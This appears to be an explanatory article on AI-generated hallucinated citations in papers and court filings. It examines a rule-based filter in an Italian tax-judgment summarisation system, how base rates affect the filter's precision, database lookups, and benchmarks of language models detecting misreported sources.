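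Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, which makes them easy to overlook. An estimated 78.8 per cent of the invented references submitted to arXiv passed its moderation. When bioRxiv preprints with invented references later appeared in journals, 85.3 per cent of those references remained.

The usual source for court cases is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better AI models and tools. Most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

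Charlotin's database mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore leaves out hallucinations that no judge noticed, and it can't be used to estimate what share of all legal citations are invented.

### How the filter decides

Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, built a system that turns Italian tax-court judgments into structured summaries. The language model DeepSeek V3 identifies the main legal questions in each judgment. For each question, it lists the facts, the outcome and the references the judge relied on, such as laws, earlier cases and legal principles. The researchers processed 328,605 judgments for about $1,150.

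A filter then compares every reference in the model's output with the text of the judgment. It is not a trained discriminator, and it does not ask a language model for a verdict. It applies three fixed tests in turn and keeps a reference that passes any of them:

1. **Text match.** The program ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation and searches the judgment for the reference.
2. **Identifier match.** Linkoln, a program that recognises Italian legal citations, converts the reference and all the citations in the judgment into standard identifiers. The filter checks whether the reference's identifier is among them.
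3. **Number and year.** The program searches the judgment for the reference's number and then for its year within 100 characters on either side.

Suppose the model lists "Cassazione n. 26689/2022", a decision of Italy's Supreme Court, and the judgment contains "Cass., sentenza 26689 del 2022". The text match fails because the wording differs. Linkoln may identify both as the same decision. If it does not, the citation still passes the third test because the number and year appear close enough together in the judgment.

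Legal principles, such as proportionality, have no number or year. The filter keeps a principle only if its name appears in the judgment and matches an entry in a list of 182 recognised principles. Legal experts compiled this list from the system's output on other judgments.

The filter checks whether the judgment mentions a cited case, not whether the case exists. It would keep an invented case that the judge had copied from a lawyer's brief, and it would remove a real and relevant case that the judgment did not mention.

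### The test on 50 judgments

Two experts with doctorates in tax law checked the system's output for 50 randomly chosen judgments. The output contained 264 citations, and 31 were hallucinated.

| | Removed by the filter | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Valid | 7 | 226 | 233 |
| Total | 36 | 228 | 264 |

The filter reduced the hallucinated share of citations from 11.7 per cent (31 of 264) to 0.9 per cent (2 of 228). Its precision was 81 per cent (29 of 36) and its recall 94 per cent (29 of 31), and it removed 3 per cent of the valid citations. These figures describe the output that users would receive, so they are direct evidence that the filter reduces hallucination. However, the sample contained only 31 hallucinated citations, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 99 per cent.

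Most of the hallucinated references were legal principles. The experts classified 20 of the 29 principles as hallucinated (69 per cent), compared with 11 of the 235 other references (4.7 per cent). In 12 of the 20 cases, the phrase appeared in the judgment but was not a legal principle. Elsewhere in the corpus, for example, the model listed "fiscal residence" as a principle. The model misclassified these phrases rather than inventing them, and the list of 182 principles is well suited to catching such errors. The other eight were real principles that the judgment did not cite.

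The filter's recall was lower for ordinary references than for hallucinations overall. It caught all 20 faulty principles but only 9 of the 11 other invented references, a recall of 82 per cent. The two it missed were court cases. Piccioli and colleagues do not say how many of the seven wrongly removed citations were principles, so the precision for other references could be anywhere from 56 to 100 per cent.

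In the two cases the filter missed, the number and year also appeared together in the judgment, but the model had given the wrong court. The filter could also compare court names, but it might then reject valid citations that abbreviate them.

A list with the invented citations removed can still be incomplete or include irrelevant citations. The experts considered only about 73 per cent of the citations that the filter kept to be relevant to the legal question. Most of the others appear in the judgment but did not help to decide that question.

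A system can avoid the problem by copying citations instead of having a language model write them. The researchers ran Linkoln alone on the judge's reasoning in 31 judgments. It found 96 per cent of the citations that one expert considered relevant and 88 per cent of the other's, compared with 77 and 78 per cent for the language model with the filter. But Linkoln included more irrelevant citations, and it cannot identify which legal question each citation helps to answer.

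### What happens when hallucinations are rarer

The precision of 81 per cent depends on the high base rate in this test. The table applies the same recall and 3 per cent loss of valid citations to 10,000 citations at different base rates. The lowest, 0.27 per cent, is the rate in PubMed Central.

| Base rate | Hallucinated | Hallucinated and removed | Valid and removed | Removed citations that are hallucinated | Hallucinated share of those kept |
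|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.7% | 1,174 | 1,098 | 265 | 81% | 0.88% |
| 5% | 500 | 468 | 285 | 62% | 0.35% |
| 1% | 100 | 94 | 297 | 24% | 0.07% |
| 0.27% | 27 | 25 | 300 | 8% | 0.02% |

When 1 per cent of citations are hallucinated, the filter still removes nearly all of them, but it also removes about three valid citations for each hallucinated one. To keep its precision at 81 per cent, it could remove only about 0.23 per cent of valid citations instead of 3 per cent.

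Automatic deletion therefore makes more sense for a chatbot's raw output than for finished papers. In the experiments that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, between 19.9 and 91.4 per cent of model-generated citations were hallucinated. In published papers, where the rate is far lower, a program could instead pass suspect references to a person. If 1 per cent of 10,000 citations were hallucinated, that person would have to look up 391 and could keep the 297 valid ones.

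A lookup can fail to find real references, as the study of research papers shows. After the researchers had searched the databases and repaired faulty titles, 1.54 per cent of references still had no match. The estimated share of hallucinated references exceeded 1.54 per cent in only one of the four collections, and only towards the end of the period, so most of the unmatched references at that stage must have been real works or ordinary errors. The researchers therefore estimated an overall rate and did not label individual references as invented.

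### Why citations suit a lookup

A discriminator that reads only the reference, without looking it up, has to rely on patterns in how models write. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes such a classifier, which reached an AUC of 0.876, and 0.834 on models left out of its training. Its main clue was that invented references list fewer authors, 1.81 on average. A newer model that listed more authors in its invented references could make that clue useless.

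A lookup can check a citation without such clues, because each citation refers to one specific work and libraries and courts keep records of those works. For American law, the non-profit Free Law Project offers a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it cannot find. Most other claims cannot be checked against a single record. A sentence about why a company failed, for instance, may combine several facts and a judgment.

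The result still depends on the database, which may lack real cases or include invented works. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that exist only as references in other papers. Their method accepted a title if Google Scholar listed it as cited by several papers, so it would have accepted an invented reference that enough authors had copied.

A lookup by title alone can also miss errors in a citation's other details. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes nonexistent papers from real papers cited with errors such as the wrong authors, year or journal. A program has to check these details separately.

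### Real sources cited for false claims

Even a perfect lookup would not flag a real case that a lawyer cites for something it does not say. Hicks says the Free Law Project's service does not check for this, and recommends reading the case carefully.

Such errors are common in the court records. Of the 50 latest decisions in a May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, 15 involved misrepresented cases, 12 involved false quotations, and 21 involved at least one of the two. In six of those 21, the database lists no invented source, so a search for non-existent cases would have found nothing wrong. The true share may be higher, since it is easier for a judge to discover that a case does not exist than that a lawyer has misread it.

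The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a trademark dispute in which one brief contained 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations. A filter that checks only whether a case exists could have caught the fake citations but would have missed the fictitious quotations.

The Italian system made similar errors. For the references that a judgment discussed in detail, DeepSeek also explained why the judge had cited them. The experts considered 80.8 per cent of these explanations faithful, so about one in five misstated the role of the citation or described something the judgment did not contain. The filter had already run on this output, but it checks only the references, so it could not have caught these errors.

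People made such mistakes long before chatbots existed. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 review of medical papers, which estimated that 25.4 per cent of citations misreported their source and that 11.9 per cent did so seriously. Estimates from individual studies ranged from 6.7 to over 80 per cent, so the average is uncertain. Even so, misreported sources appear to be far more common in published research than invented ones.

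The higher base rate would make false alarms less of a problem. If 11.9 per cent of citations were seriously wrong, and a checker had HalluGuard's error rates on RAGTruth, about 53 per cent of the citations it flagged would be seriously wrong. At the 0.27 per cent rate of invented references in PubMed Central, only about 2 per cent of the references it flagged would be invented. But a checker may make more errors on scientific papers than on RAGTruth, because the mistakes can be subtle. For instance, a paper may report a difficulty with analysing opinions on Twitter, and a later author may cite it as a finding about all social media.

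To test whether language models can recognise such mistakes, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,453 citations, each with a passage from the cited paper, and labelled each citation as correct or as one of nine types of error. They tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Errors that require an understanding of the passage, such as overgeneralising a finding, were the hardest for all the models. Reasoning before answering helped the models much more with identifying what was wrong than with deciding whether to flag a citation. It raised macro-F1 by 13.0 points on average when the models had to choose among all ten labels, but by only 1.4 points when the researchers reduced the answers to correct or incorrect.

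These tests are easier than checking a real paper in one respect, because the models received the relevant passage, which a checker would normally have to find in a long article or judgment. The mix of examples is also unrealistic, since about 65 per cent of the citations are wrong and the researchers distorted citations deliberately instead of collecting natural errors. The tests are also limited by human disagreement about whether a real case supports a claim, which is harder to settle than whether a case exists. When two annotators independently labelled samples of the wrong citations, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.76 for one source of data and 0.63 for the other.
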